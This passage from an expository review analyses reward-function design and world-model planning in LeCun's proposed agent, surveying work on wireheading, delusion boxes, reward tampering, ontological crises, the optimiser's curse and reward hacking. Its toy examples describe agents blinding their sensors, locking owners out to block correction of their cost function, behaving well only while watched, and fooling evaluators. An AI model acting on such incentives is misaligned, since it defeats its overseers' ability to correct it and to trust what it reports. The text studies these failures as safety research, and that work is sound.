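Byrnes has since widened the complaint to reinforcement learning as a whole, observing in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) that a 300-page textbook on the subject may spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. To illustrate the difficulty, he notes that a penalty for lying, which sounds wise, is in practice the same as a penalty for getting caught lying, which sounds dangerous, because only detected lies can be penalised. He calls LeCun's treatment of the intrinsic cost "cursory and flawed", but credits LeCun with having a proposal at all, which Byrnes considers better than most of the field.

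Byrnes starts from the human brain, which he takes as evidence that a suitable reward function can exist. He guesses that the brain's reward function would take hundreds of lines of pseudocode, or perhaps a few thousand, and that nobody yet knows what they are. His *Reward Function Design* separates "behaviorist" rewards, which depend only on outward behaviour and the state of the world, from rewards that also depend on what the agent is thinking. For example, a person can feel bad on realising that a distant friend is suffering, without seeing or hearing any sign of it. Byrnes suspects that human kindness relies on this second kind of reward, and that it involves the brain reading its own thoughts in a rudimentary way. LeCun's intrinsic cost could perhaps work similarly, since it takes latent states as input, and these can include things the agent infers without seeing them. For example,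 a cost term that responded to an inferred injury behind a shelf would be a start.

Byrnes also considers stopping the critic's training before it fits the reward function too closely, so that it doesn't learn to exploit the function's errors. But the agent's goals would then depend on which experiences happened to come first. He says he has no elegant solution to this dilemma.

LeCun's aviation analogy implies a different approach, in which engineers build early versions, watch them fail and improve them. Byrnes's 2026 article responds to a similar suggestion with a story that Joel Lehman and colleagues published in 2018. A program that played noughts and crosses on an infinite board learned to request moves so far away that its opponents ran out of memory and crashed. The programmers could patch that because the program had no knowledge of the outside world and they could always respond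 to what it did. A capable planner could predict the patch and act to prevent it, perhaps by behaving well while people were watching. Byrnes adds that researchers have been able to study small, ruthless programs of this kind for decades without finding a general solution.

The disagreement is about timing as much as design. If capability grows as gradually as LeCun expects, engineers may see many failures while their agents are still too weak to interfere with repairs. But the engineers would also have to learn lessons that apply to stronger agents, and Byrnes doubts they would. He names AMI Labs among the groups taking the dangerous route, which he calls terrifying but not certain to be fatal. He thinks a solution probably exists.

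LeCun doesn't appear to have answered the critique in public. Byrnes ended the 2023 post by asking him to say directly whether he considers the problem worth working on, and repeated the criticism in articles of December 2025 and July 2026 without mentioning a reply. LeCun came closest to the subject in an August 2025 post, where he named submission and empathy as guardrails but did not explain how a cost module would compute either.

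## What the cost is computed from

Engineers writing a cost term, for empathy or anything else, also have to choose whether to compute it from the images the agent's sensors will deliver or from the world state the agent infers from them. The agent can also score the future with its current cost function or with whatever function it will have by then. Theorists studied these options for idealised agents well before LeCun's paper, and most of their findings apply to his planner.

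A cleaning robot provides a simple example for comparing the options. Its room contains ten pieces of litter, and its cost is one point for each piece of litter plus the effort it spends. Cleaning the room takes 1 point of effort, and taping over its camera takes 0.1. The robot's world model correctly predicts the result of each plan.

| Plan | Litter in the predicted picture, plus effort | Litter in the inferred room, plus effort |
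|---|---|---|
| Clean the room | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Cover the camera | 0 + 0.1 = 0.1 | 10 + 0.1 = 10.1 |
| Do nothing | 10 + 0 = 10 | 10 + 0 = 10 |

### Scoring the picture

A robot that scores predicted pictures covers its camera, which gives a cost of 0.1. Ring and Orseau generalized this problem in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). Their "delusion box" stands for any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs. The environment sends an observation $o^e$, the agent supplies a small program $d$ as part of its action, and the agent then receives $d(o^e)$. At the start, $d$ leaves the observation unchanged. Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of agent would reprogram $d$ if they had unlimited computing power.

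A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of the observation, so it can program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. It doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. If $P$ is the probability it gives to the box and $\bar r$ is the average reward it expects without using it, then using the box is worth at least $P$ per step, and not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$. The agent therefore uses the box as soon as

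$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 from doing the job as intended needs to be about 67% sure of the box, and one that expects 0.9 needs to be about 91% sure. Doing well at the job only delays the switch, because the agent can raise $P$ by exploring.

Agents that seek a goal defined by their observations, or that try to predict their next observation, also use the box. Ring and Orseau considered four kinds of agent, and only the one that seeks knowledge doesn't use the box, because it learns nothing from a display it programmed itself. They call their results "statements" backed by "arguments" rather than theorems, but the central step is as simple as comparing 0.1 with 1.

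The robot also has a reason to guard the tape, since anyone who peels it off raises the cost again. Ring and Orseau make this point with a simplified case where the environment can replace the agent's program with a useless one. A reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box then has the same best policy as an agent whose only task is to keep its own program intact.

Researchers often call such behaviour **wireheading**, after experiments from 1954 in which rats kept pressing a button to stimulate their brain's pleasure centre through an electrode, and forgot to eat. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, prefer the term **reward tampering**. They distinguish tampering with the input to the reward function, as the tape does, from tampering with the function itself, and the two need different remedies.

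### Scoring the inferred room

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, started from the observation that people don't usually care about their sensations in the way Ring and Orseau's agents do. His dogs were out of sight while he was writing, but he believed that they were resting in the kitchen, and it was their happiness that mattered to him. He proposed that an agent should first infer a model of its environment and then compute its utility (cost with the sign reversed) from the contents of that model:

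$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z).$$

Here $h$ is the history of actions and observations, $q$ is the learned model, and $z$ is one possible history of the model's hidden states. The cleaning robot now expects ten pieces of litter behind the tape, so covering the camera has a cost of 10.1 and the robot chooses to clean.

Hibbard tested the idea on a toy world of three on-off variables, of which the agent sees two. The agent scores a point whenever one of its actions matches the third. The variables follow a fixed pattern, except for a 1% chance of a deviation at each step. The agent can overwrite what it sees, but Hibbard proved that it won't, because it would miss the deviations and its guesses would get worse. In a world with no randomness, the agent would lose this reason not to overwrite what it sees once it had learned the pattern. Hibbard worked through examples and did not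 prove the result for a broad class of agents.

The price of this approach is that designers have to write the cost before the model exists. Hibbard suggests that they supply specifications, such as descriptions, pictures or recordings, which the agent then matches to structures in whatever model it learns. A utility function that depends on John Smith's health needs something in the model that corresponds to John Smith and something that corresponds to his health. If nothing matches, the agent fails or goes on learning in the hope that something will. (Byrnes's Prosociality Score Model is one guess at how to do the matching for human feelings.)

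The match can also be slightly wrong. If the robot's cost term counts only litter on open floor, sweeping everything under the rug, at an effort of 0.3, has a lower total cost than cleaning. This involves no tampering, and Everitt and colleagues say that their remedies for tampering do not address the problem of specifying a good reward. The model may be wrong as well. Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol on the table for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it.

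What the model represents depends on its training. Everitt and colleagues point out that training a model to predict observations encourages it to track the state of the task only if some future observation could reveal that state. If the tape sometimes comes off, a model that predicts far enough ahead is more accurate if it keeps representing the litter underneath. A model that predicts only the next frame can drop the litter from its state without losing accuracy, because the next frame is black whether or not the litter is there. The second column of the table then becomes the same as the first, even though the cost is nominally computed from a state.

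Existing JEPA planners are trained to predict the next observation, and they score plans by how close the predicted result is to a goal image. If that image shows a tidy room, putting tape over the camera would score badly because a black frame looks nothing like the goal, but fixing a photograph of a tidy room in front of the lens might score perfectly. If the encoder looks at one frame at a time, the planner would score the photograph the same as real cleaning, because these planners have no cost term for effort.

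### When the model changes its categories

A fixed cost function computed from the model's latent state can break when retraining changes what the numbers in that state represent, as in the earlier example of the pain scorer. If the number that represented litter on the floor came to represent litter in the bin, cleaning would have a cost of 10 + 1 = 11 and doing nothing would have a cost of 0, so the robot would stop cleaning.

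A more serious problem than swapped numbers is that a new model may not contain the old categories. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that learned classical physics and has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, where atoms are not clearly defined objects, it has to work out what its goal refers to before it can plan.

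De Blanc's proposal is to translate. He looks for a table $\varphi$ that gives, for each state $s'$ of the new model, the probability that it corresponds to each state $s$ of the old one. The agent then scores new states by their old counterparts:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s') = \sum_s \varphi(s \mid s')\, U_{\text{old}}(s).$$

To find $\varphi$, a program also builds a table that translates in the other direction, and adjusts both tables until either model can be used in place of the other. If the agent translates a state, takes an action in the other model and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same prediction as if it had taken the action in the original model. The two models should also predict the same sensor readings.

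He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that the corridor has five. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one and split the new middle position about evenly between the two old middle ones, so the agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end. If its goal had been the third of the four old positions, the same table would have given the five new ones scores of 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0, and the agent would have gone to the fourth. That result is defensible, though there is no obviously right answer.

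De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It handles only models with a finite list of states and unchanged sensors and actions, and it needs too much computation for large ones. It can't handle a latent state made of hundreds of continuous numbers. A goal picture partly avoids the difficulty because the retrained encoder can encode it again, but a fixed cost term that reads litter from a particular place in the latent state can't be updated this way.

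### Scoring the future with the present cost

So far the robot has not changed its own cost function. Suppose it now has a settings panel where, with an effort of 0.1, it can set the cost of litter to zero. If it scores each future with the cost function it will have by then, changing the setting has a total cost of 0.1, which is lower than the cost of cleaning, so it changes the setting. If it scores every future with its current cost function, the ten pieces of litter still count, changing the setting has a total cost of 10.1, and the robot cleans.

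Everitt and colleagues trace this rule to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it in 2007 for programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. They analyse it with diagrams in which arrows show what can influence what. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to its score. Such a diagram can rule out an incentive, though it can't establish that one exists. Under the rule, changing the future cost function no longer affects the score directly, but it can still affect the score by changing what the agent does later.

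Suppose the robot's cost function wrongly counts toys as litter, and its owner plans to correct this tonight. Four toys will be on the floor tomorrow. The robot predicts that, once corrected, it will leave them there, which its present cost function scores as 4. If it locks the owner out, with an effort of 0.2, it can throw the toys away tomorrow with an effort of 1, for a total of 1.2. Because 1.2 is lower than 4, the robot locks the owner out. The rule that stopped it from tampering with its cost function has given it a reason to stop others from correcting that function.

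The robot reaches that conclusion only because it takes into account that its cost function will change. It could instead plan as though it would keep its present cost function and control every later action. Letting the owner in would then appear to cost 1, the effort of throwing the toys away tomorrow, while locking the door would still cost 1.2. The robot would let the owner in, but in the morning it would leave the toys where they are. Everitt and colleagues call the two kinds of agent TI-considering and TI-ignoring, where TI stands for time-inconsistency.

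In a small grid world, the best policy differs for each agent. Each starts with a faulty function that rewards it for collecting rocks. Visiting the user corrects the function to reward diamonds instead, and the agent can also change the function's settings itself. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent changes the settings so that both rocks and diamonds are rewarded, then collects both. A TI-considering agent avoids the user and collects rocks. A TI-ignoring agent neither avoids the user nor changes the settings, and ends up collecting diamonds as intended.

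The indifference depends on two assumptions, which according to the paper may hold only partly in practice. The score must depend on the state of the world, not on the function itself. The function must also be private, so that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If an agent could show others its code to prove that it will cooperate, it would have a reason to change that code.

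The same choice arises for the world model. If retraining will change what the numbers used to compute the cost represent, an agent that takes this into account may try to prevent the retraining. Applying De Blanc's translation to the cost at every update would remove that motive as well.

Designers can also make the agent uncertain about its goal, which gives it a reason to welcome corrections instead of merely not minding them. Suppose the robot thinks the toys are as likely to be litter as not. Leaving the four toys has an expected cost of 2. If throwing away wanted toys costs 10, clearing them has an expected cost of 1 + 5 = 6. Asking the owner first lowers the expected cost to 0.5, because the robot then makes the effort only if the toys are litter. Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent may interrogate people by force to get information. Its designers must also supply the rule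 for treating a person's behaviour as evidence about the goal, and a bad rule may lead the agent to dismiss a genuine correction.

### LeCun's planner and its critic

LeCun's intrinsic cost is computed from predicted latent states, and his world model is supposed to fill in what the sensors miss, so in principle the design scores the inferred state of the room. The planning formula applies the present cost function to the whole horizon. It also minimises over the complete sequence of actions as if the agent would carry them all out, which makes the agent TI-ignoring (it ignores time inconsistency), whether or not LeCun intended this. Everitt and colleagues recommend almost exactly this combination and conclude that, under reasonable assumptions, the resulting agent has no incentive to tamper.

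That conclusion doesn't extend to the off switch. The switch's effect on the motors is a fact about the world, so a good world model will learn it, and the argument about hunger and shutdown still holds.

The critic is a bigger weakness, because it learns its forecasts from recorded costs. Suppose a cloth once fell over the robot's camera for a day. The perception module saw no litter, the memory recorded costs of 0, and the critic learned that a covered camera leads to low costs. Suppose the robot now searches one step ahead and uses the critic's forecast for the rest of the day. If it cleans, the critic forecasts a cost of 15 from further litter, for a total of 0 + 1 + 15 = 16. If it covers the camera, the critic forecasts 0, for a total of 10 + 0.1 + 0 = 10.1. The robot therefore tapes over the camera, even though its intrinsic cost correctly counted all ten pieces of litter.

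More experience won't correct this critic, because each day under the tape adds more zeros to the memory. It would correct a critic that had mistaken exit signs for charging docks. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues found that traditional reinforcement-learning methods do badly when reward signals are sometimes false, even under strong simplifying assumptions. A commenter on Byrnes's critique of LeCun made the related point that an agent might get around an immutable cost module by interfering with its senses or planting false memories.

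The critic's forecasts can also reflect changes to the cost function, whose weights LeCun's configurator changes routinely. Suppose the owner sometimes switches the robot to a playtime setting, in which toys on the floor add no cost. On an ordinary day, the robot incurs a cost of about 1 for clearing them up. During playtime, four toys lie on the floor and the recorded cost is 0. A critic trained on the recorded costs forecasts 0 after a switch to playtime and about 1 otherwise, so the robot has a reason to get itself switched to playtime.

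Recomputing the old costs with the present function, which LeCun's memory would allow because it also stores the states, would replace one error with the other. The playtime hours would then score 4, and the robot would have a reason to keep the owner away from the panel. Everitt and colleagues cite work suggesting that a similar difference exists between standard algorithms. Some variants of SARSA, which learns from what the agent goes on to do, may account for future changes, while Q-learning, which learns about the best action available, may ignore them. To make LeCun's critic indifferent to the panel, its developers would have to train it on what would have happened had the setting stayed the same, perhaps using futures that the world model simulates. His paper doesn't discuss this choice.

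### Turner's argument against searching for the best score

Suppose all of this works, and the robot scores the inferred room with its present cost function and an accurate critic. One plan it considers leaves its camera, memory and settings untouched, and arranges the litter into a pattern that its world model represents as carpet. The effort is 0.5 and the inferred litter is 0, so this plan has a lower total cost than cleaning.

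Alex Turner, known for the power-seeking theorems, argued in 2022 that designers invite this whenever they build an agent to find the plan that an evaluator rates highest. Such an agent seeks high ratings, and a clean room is only one way to get them. Turner connects this to the **optimiser's curse**, the statistical effect that also worries Byrnes, in which a wider search favours options with larger errors in their scores. He doesn't think a simpler goal, such as planting flowers, would help much, because a powerful enough search would also find a way to fool that evaluator. He was about 95% confident that nobody will train an evaluator that is secure against a planner as intelligent as itself.

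His illustration is a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. In one version, the boy cares about doing whatever she would rate as hard work, and he plans by consulting his mental model of her. At first he studies. As he gets smarter, he notices that his model of her gives higher ratings to plans that involve the gym teacher, whom she has a crush on. Eventually he finds that drawing certain scribbles on a blackboard with his head tilted at 63 degrees makes the model give a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine.

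In Turner's alternative version, the boy cares about working hard. He still predicts outcomes and compares plans. When his friends start talking about a video game, he foresees that he will daydream through his maths class, so he finds an excuse to walk away. But he thinks of a few plans related to his work and picks a good one, rather than searching for whatever his own judgement would rate highest. He also has a reason to avoid thoughts that would corrupt that judgement. Turner accepts that other people could still deceive this boy, and that one of his desires could mislead another, as when his taste for luxury leads him to see a golden laptop as a way to help the economy.

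Someone objected that the argument is too broad, because an evaluator that gives 1 to a single exact sequence of movements and 0 to everything else can't be fooled. Turner agreed and restricted his claim to cases where people want the agent to find a good plan that they couldn't have written down themselves, which are the cases where anyone would want a planner.

Byrnes thought Turner was conflating two situations. In the first, the agent does whatever its internal evaluator favours, which is close to being true of any agent by definition. In the second, the agent's world model represents its own evaluator, and the agent's goal is to make that evaluator output a high score. Only the second agent tries to fool itself. Turner replied that he had no objection to the first. LeCun's planner is of the first kind, because it uses its cost function to score predicted states and does not aim to influence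 the function itself. It still picks the litter-as-carpet plan, because a wide search finds such errors even when the planner isn't looking for them.

Rohin Shah objects that the alternative moves the problem to an earlier stage. Somebody has to train the agent to care about clean rooms, by rewarding it when it seems to have cleaned one. If the agent holds up a photograph of a tidy floor during training and its trainers reward it by mistake, they are teaching it to care about photographs. An evaluator therefore has to withstand the agent's tricks in either case. Turner's side can answer that it has to do so only during training, while the agent is weaker. Shah doubts that this helps much, because an agent that keeps learning must also keep its values intact as it becomes more capable, and the caution this requires could equally go into an evaluator. He would also let the evaluator see all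 the reasoning behind a plan, which makes it harder to fool than if it saw only the finished plan.

Another commenter defended the search, arguing that an agent has to plan against some learned measure of success when it has no good behaviour to imitate and no easy way to practise. LeCun designed his agent for that situation. A planner can still borrow part of Turner's alternative by considering fewer plans. If all the candidate plans came from a network trained on recordings of people cleaning, they would be unlikely to include arranging litter to look like carpet, but just as unlikely to include a better way to clean than any in the recordings.

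## What has been proved about planning with an imperfect model

Comparing fewer plans also protects a planner from random error. Suppose that 100 routes would each cost the warehouse trolley exactly 20. The world model's estimates average 20 with a standard deviation of 2, so most lie between 18 and 22. The search returns the route with the lowest estimate, which will be about 15, but the trolley's actual cost on that route is 20.

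### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, analysed this effect in decision analysis, where analysts recommend the option with the highest estimated value. If all the plans are equally good, and the errors in their estimated values are independent and follow the same bell curve, the effect depends only on how many plans the search compares.

| Plans compared | Expected error in the winner's favour (standard deviations) |
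|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

The effect does not require a normal distribution. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof, which applies to costs as follows. Call the plan with the lowest true cost the best plan. The plan that the search picks has an estimated cost no higher than the best plan's and a true cost no lower. The picked plan's true cost minus its estimated cost is therefore at least as large as the same difference for the best plan. Because the estimates are right on average, this difference averages zero for the best plan, so it must average zero or more for the picked plan.

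When all the routes are equally good, the search does no harm beyond the disappointment. When some are better than others, the search usually finds a good one and the disappointment shrinks, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. According to their 2007 correction, a decision-maker choosing among three options spaced one standard deviation apart picks the best one 73% of the time and is disappointed by 0.54 standard deviations on average. With a spacing of three standard deviations, those figures are 98% and 0.07.

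Correlated errors also shrink the effect. Ben-Haim reproduces an example with two equally good options, each of which an analyst is equally likely to overrate or underrate by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one option is overrated. If the errors always match, the chance is 50% and the winner's estimate is right on average. A planner's errors are somewhere in between. If its model underestimates friction everywhere, it overrates every route by a similar amount and the ranking stays the same. For 1,000 plans, the expected error in the winner's favour falls from 3.24 standard deviations when the errors are independent to about 1 when they all have a correlation of 0.9 with one another.

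If the model's errors are larger in unfamiliar states, the search is also biased towards those states. Suppose 990 of the trolley's 1,000 routes use ordinary aisles, where the model's errors have a standard deviation of 1, and ten cross a wet ramp that the training data never covered, where the standard deviation is 5. All the routes still have the same true cost. On average, the lowest predicted cost will be about 3.2 too low among the ordinary routes and about 7.7 too low among the ramp routes. The search picks a ramp route about 95% of the time, although only 1% of the routes use the ramp. If the ramp is dangerous, the search is strongly biased towards danger, even if the cost function has no fault.

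Smith and Winkler propose pulling each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand, more strongly when the estimate is noisier. If true costs vary between routes with a standard deviation of 1, the right correction halves the apparent advantage of an ordinary route, from 3.2 to 1.6, and divides that of a ramp route by 26, from 7.7 to 0.3, so the trolley stays in the aisles. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probabilities would come from. That question is hard to answer for a learned model, because the correction requires an estimate of how wrong the model is about the ramp. Researchers have tried a rough version of this remedy, uncertainty penalties, on policies trained inside learned models.

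### The simulation lemma

The selection effect depends on how large the model's errors are, and these build up as a planner predicts one step after another. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published the standard result on this, the **simulation lemma**, in 2002. Roughly, a model that is nearly right about every single step is also nearly right about the long-run cost of any policy (a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state), but the possible error grows quickly with the horizon.

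To state it exactly, let $\delta$ be the largest share of probability that the model puts in the wrong place for any state and action. If the ramp makes the trolley slip 3% of the time and the model predicts 2%, the error there is 0.01. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, and suppose the model knows these costs exactly. (The original papers use rewards between 0 and 1, which give the same bounds.) If $J(\pi)$ is the true expected discounted cost of a policy $\pi$, and $\hat J(\pi)$ is the cost that the model predicts, then

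$$\big| J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi) \big| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the effective horizon is 100 steps and the total cost can't exceed 100. A model error of 0.01 gives a bound of 99. An error of 0.02 gives a bound of 198, which is useless because it is above the maximum possible cost.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, traced the problem to double counting. The usual proof lets the model misplace another 1% of all the probability at every step, for ever. But once a predicted future has parted from the real one, it can't part from it again. At least 99% of the remaining overlap survives each step, so after 100 steps the model and the world still share at least 37% of their futures. Writing $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$ for the effective horizon, Lobel and Parr's bound becomes

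$$\big| J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi) \big| \;\le\; B, \qquad B = h - \frac{h}{1 + (h-1)\,\delta}.$$

The two errors in the example now give bounds of about 50 and 66. The formula cannot be tightened without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr constructed a two-state example that reaches the bound.

A planner follows the policy with the lowest predicted cost, rather than an arbitrary one. The model may underestimate that policy's cost by up to $B$ and overestimate the optimal policy's cost by up to $B$, so the planner's policy can have a true cost up to $2B$ higher than the optimal policy's. At a horizon of 100 steps, a model error of 0.0001 limits this loss to about 2. An error of 0.01 limits it only to 99.5, when the largest possible loss is 100.

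### Two policies in the wrong order

Large errors in predicted cost can also be harmless. If the model adds 5 to the cost of every route, the trolley still takes the best one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a paper from the University of Edinburgh and Stanford University, therefore defines model exploitation by the order in which a model ranks policies. A model is exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

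$$J(\pi) < J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad \hat J(\pi) > \hat J(\pi').$$

In other words, $\pi$ is really cheaper, but the model predicts that $\pi'$ is.

The paper's main theorem is that a model is almost always exploitable when the agent has enough policies to choose from. The theorem applies to any set of policies that contains a region with some volume, where every action probability can change slightly in any direction without the policy leaving the set. On such a set, a model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies in exactly the order of their true costs. The only other exception is the trivial case in which all the policies have the same cost, in reality or according to the model.

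The theorem still holds when the agent is restricted to the set of all policies within a small margin of the best one, or to the set of policies that pick a favourite action at least 99% of the time.

An example with two parameters shows the idea behind the proof. Suppose the trolley's policy takes the ramp at one junction with probability $p$ and waits at another with probability $q$. Near the current settings, raising $p$ by one percentage point lowers the true cost by 0.03 and the predicted cost by 0.01. Raising $q$ by one point lowers the true cost by 0.01 and the predicted cost by 0.03. Raising $p$ by one point and lowering $q$ by two therefore changes the true cost by −0.03 + 0.02 = −0.01 and the predicted cost by −0.01 + 0.06 = +0.05, so the new policy is better but the model ranks it as worse.

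The gradient of a cost is the direction in which it rises fastest. Whenever the gradients of the true and predicted costs point in different directions, some small step lowers one cost and raises the other. Avoiding such reversals therefore requires the gradients to point the same way at every policy in the region. The hardest part of the proof shows that a model that meets this condition must rank all policies correctly, including those outside the region. This step uses the fact that expected cost is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, so its values in a small region determine its values everywhere else.

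This argument proves that a reversal exists but not how large it is. The two policies may have to differ only very slightly, in which case choosing the wrong one loses very little reward. In the paper's examples, which have three states and a maximum total reward of 10, one faulty model produces a reversal of about 0.3 and another produces one of about 2.

### The same theorem for faulty costs

The definition adapts one for reward functions from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), which calls a proxy reward hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. If the designers reward only the attic, the robot prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning both other rooms, although the owner prefers two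 clean rooms to one. If they reward the attic and the bedroom, the robot may be indifferent to the kitchen, but it never prefers something the owner likes less.

That second proxy is safe only while the robot chooses between fixed lists of rooms. Suppose it can also choose at random. Cleaning the attic and the kitchen is worth 2 to the owner and 1 under the proxy. Cleaning the attic and the bedroom with a probability of 60%, and otherwise nothing, is worth 1.2 under both measures. The robot therefore chooses the gamble, although the owner would prefer the first plan. Skalse and colleagues proved that, on any policy set with volume, a proxy is hackable unless it is constant or ranks policies exactly as the true reward does. They conclude that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable with respect to people's broader values.

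The theorem implies that LeCun's intrinsic cost will rank some pair of policies in the wrong order if its terms leave out something people care about and the agent can choose from a large enough set of policies. It does not establish how much the omission matters.

Skalse and colleagues' proof doesn't carry over directly to world models. A policy's expected reward is the expected number of times it takes each action in each state, multiplied by the reward for doing so and summed over all states and actions. This total is linear in the reward function but generally not in the world model, because changing a prediction at one step also changes how often the policy reaches later states. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* avoids this difficulty with a gradient argument, which also gives Skalse and colleagues' theorem as a special case.

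A faulty reward function can cause any reversal that a faulty model can, as well as some that no faulty model can. For example, if the reward depends only on which button the agent presses, and the agent's policy ignores the state, a wrong prediction of the next state doesn't change the predicted reward.

### A short list of policies

An engineer might hope to escape both theorems by giving the agent a finite list of policies, which has no volume. For rewards, this helps in one respect. Skalse and colleagues proved that a finite list always allows a proxy that is imperfect but safe, in the sense that it may treat two different policies as equal, or two equal ones as different, but never reverses a pair. (The 2026 paper adds a minor condition that their statement had omitted.)

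No such guarantee holds for world models. The 2026 paper gives a counterexample with two states and three policies. One policy collects a reward in both states, another in only one, and the third in neither. Every possible model ranks these policies in the same order, so there is no imperfect but safe model. The example disproves the general guarantee but is harmless in itself, because no model of that world can cause the agent to misrank the three policies.

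Other short lists of policies are dangerous. Suppose the trolley can choose only between the ramp, with a true cost of 6, and an aisle, with a true cost of 4. If the model predicts 3 for the ramp and 4 for the aisle, the true ranking is reversed even with only these two policies, and the trolley takes the ramp. Nobody has yet found a general condition that separates the safe lists from the dangerous ones, and according to the paper, a simple one probably doesn't exist.

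The simulation lemma guarantees that the model ranks the policies on the list correctly if the true costs of every two differ by more than $2B$. An engineer could use this for a list of five well-tested routines with very different costs, but a list of thousands will almost certainly contain pairs whose costs are closer than that.

### The safe horizon

Since small reversals do little damage, the 2026 paper also asks when larger ones are impossible. It sets a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and looks for pairs in which the true costs differ by more than $\varepsilon$ one way and the predicted costs differ by more than $\varepsilon$ the other way. The two gaps add up to more than $2\varepsilon$, and the model's errors on the two policies have to account for all of it. Each error is at most $B$, so such a reversal requires $B > \varepsilon$. Setting $B$ equal to $\varepsilon$ and solving for the effective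 horizon gives

$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

If $1/(1-\gamma)$ is at most $H$, no set of policies contains a reversal larger than $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 1$ and a model error of 0.01, the square root is $\sqrt{400} = 20$, so the safe horizon $H$ is $(2 + 20)/2 = 11$ steps. For an error of 0.0001, the square root is 200 and the safe horizon is 101 steps. Planning about ten times further ahead therefore requires a model error 100 times smaller.

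A warehouse with two lanes shows why the limit can't be any higher. The left lane is always clear. In the right lane, the trolley has a 1% chance at each step of jamming permanently, after which every step costs 1. The model is perfect except that it swaps the two lanes. At an effective horizon of 11 steps, choosing the right lane by mistake adds an expected cost of exactly 1. At 100 steps, the same mistake adds about 50.

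The bound is this severe partly because the tolerance is fixed. A reversal of 1 is about 9% of the largest possible total at a horizon of 11 steps, but only 1% at a horizon of 101. If the designers instead tolerate reversals of up to 10% of the largest total, the bound allows about 12 steps for an error of 0.01 and about 1,112 for an error of 0.0001, so the horizon grows almost in inverse proportion to the error.

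Guardrail costs have the opposite effect. Suppose ordinary steps cost up to 1, but hitting someone costs 1,000. The formula requires costs between 0 and 1, so every cost must be divided by 1,000, and a reversal of 1 becomes a tolerance of 0.001. With a model error of 0.0001, the safe horizon falls from 101 steps to fewer than four. A large guardrail cost makes the agent avoid the harms its model predicts, but it also magnifies the effect of a small error in the predicted probability of harm.

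### Shorter horizons for poorer models

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) had already arrived at similar advice in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* by treating planning as a statistical problem. They distinguish the discount factor $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ that people use to judge the agent from the discount factor $\gamma$ that the agent uses to plan. When the model is learned from limited data, a smaller $\gamma$ can make the agent perform better, even though it makes the agent short-sighted.

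Their explanation is that a short horizon leaves fewer policies in contention. At $\gamma = 0$ the agent simply takes the cheapest immediate action, so, barring ties, only one policy can ever look best, whatever the model predicts. As $\gamma$ rises, more policies could look best under some model. In a problem with ten states and two actions, the number eventually reaches at least 256 out of a possible 1,024. This resembles the optimiser's curse, since a longer list gives the search more chances to find a policy that the model overrates. Their bound on the agent's loss, for costs between 0 and 1, has a term for each side of the trade-off:

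$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)} \;+\; \frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,|\Pi_\gamma|}{p}} .$$

Here $n$ is the number of times the data cover each action in each state, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of candidate policies, and the bound holds with probability $1-p$. The left-hand term bounds the loss from short-sighted planning and falls to zero as $\gamma$ approaches $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. The right-hand term bounds the loss from errors in the learned model, which rises with $\gamma$ and falls with more data.

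Jiang and colleagues tested the idea on 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions. They learned each model from between 5 and 50 recordings of ten random steps, planned with various discount factors, and evaluated the resulting policies with $\gamma_{\text{eval}} = 0.99$. On average, the best discount factor for planning stayed below about 0.65, an effective horizon of less than three steps, and it rose with more data. They saw the same pattern in a larger problem, RockSample, where the planner had a correct simulator but could sample only some of the possible futures. An intermediate search depth worked best, and the best depth increased with the number of samples.

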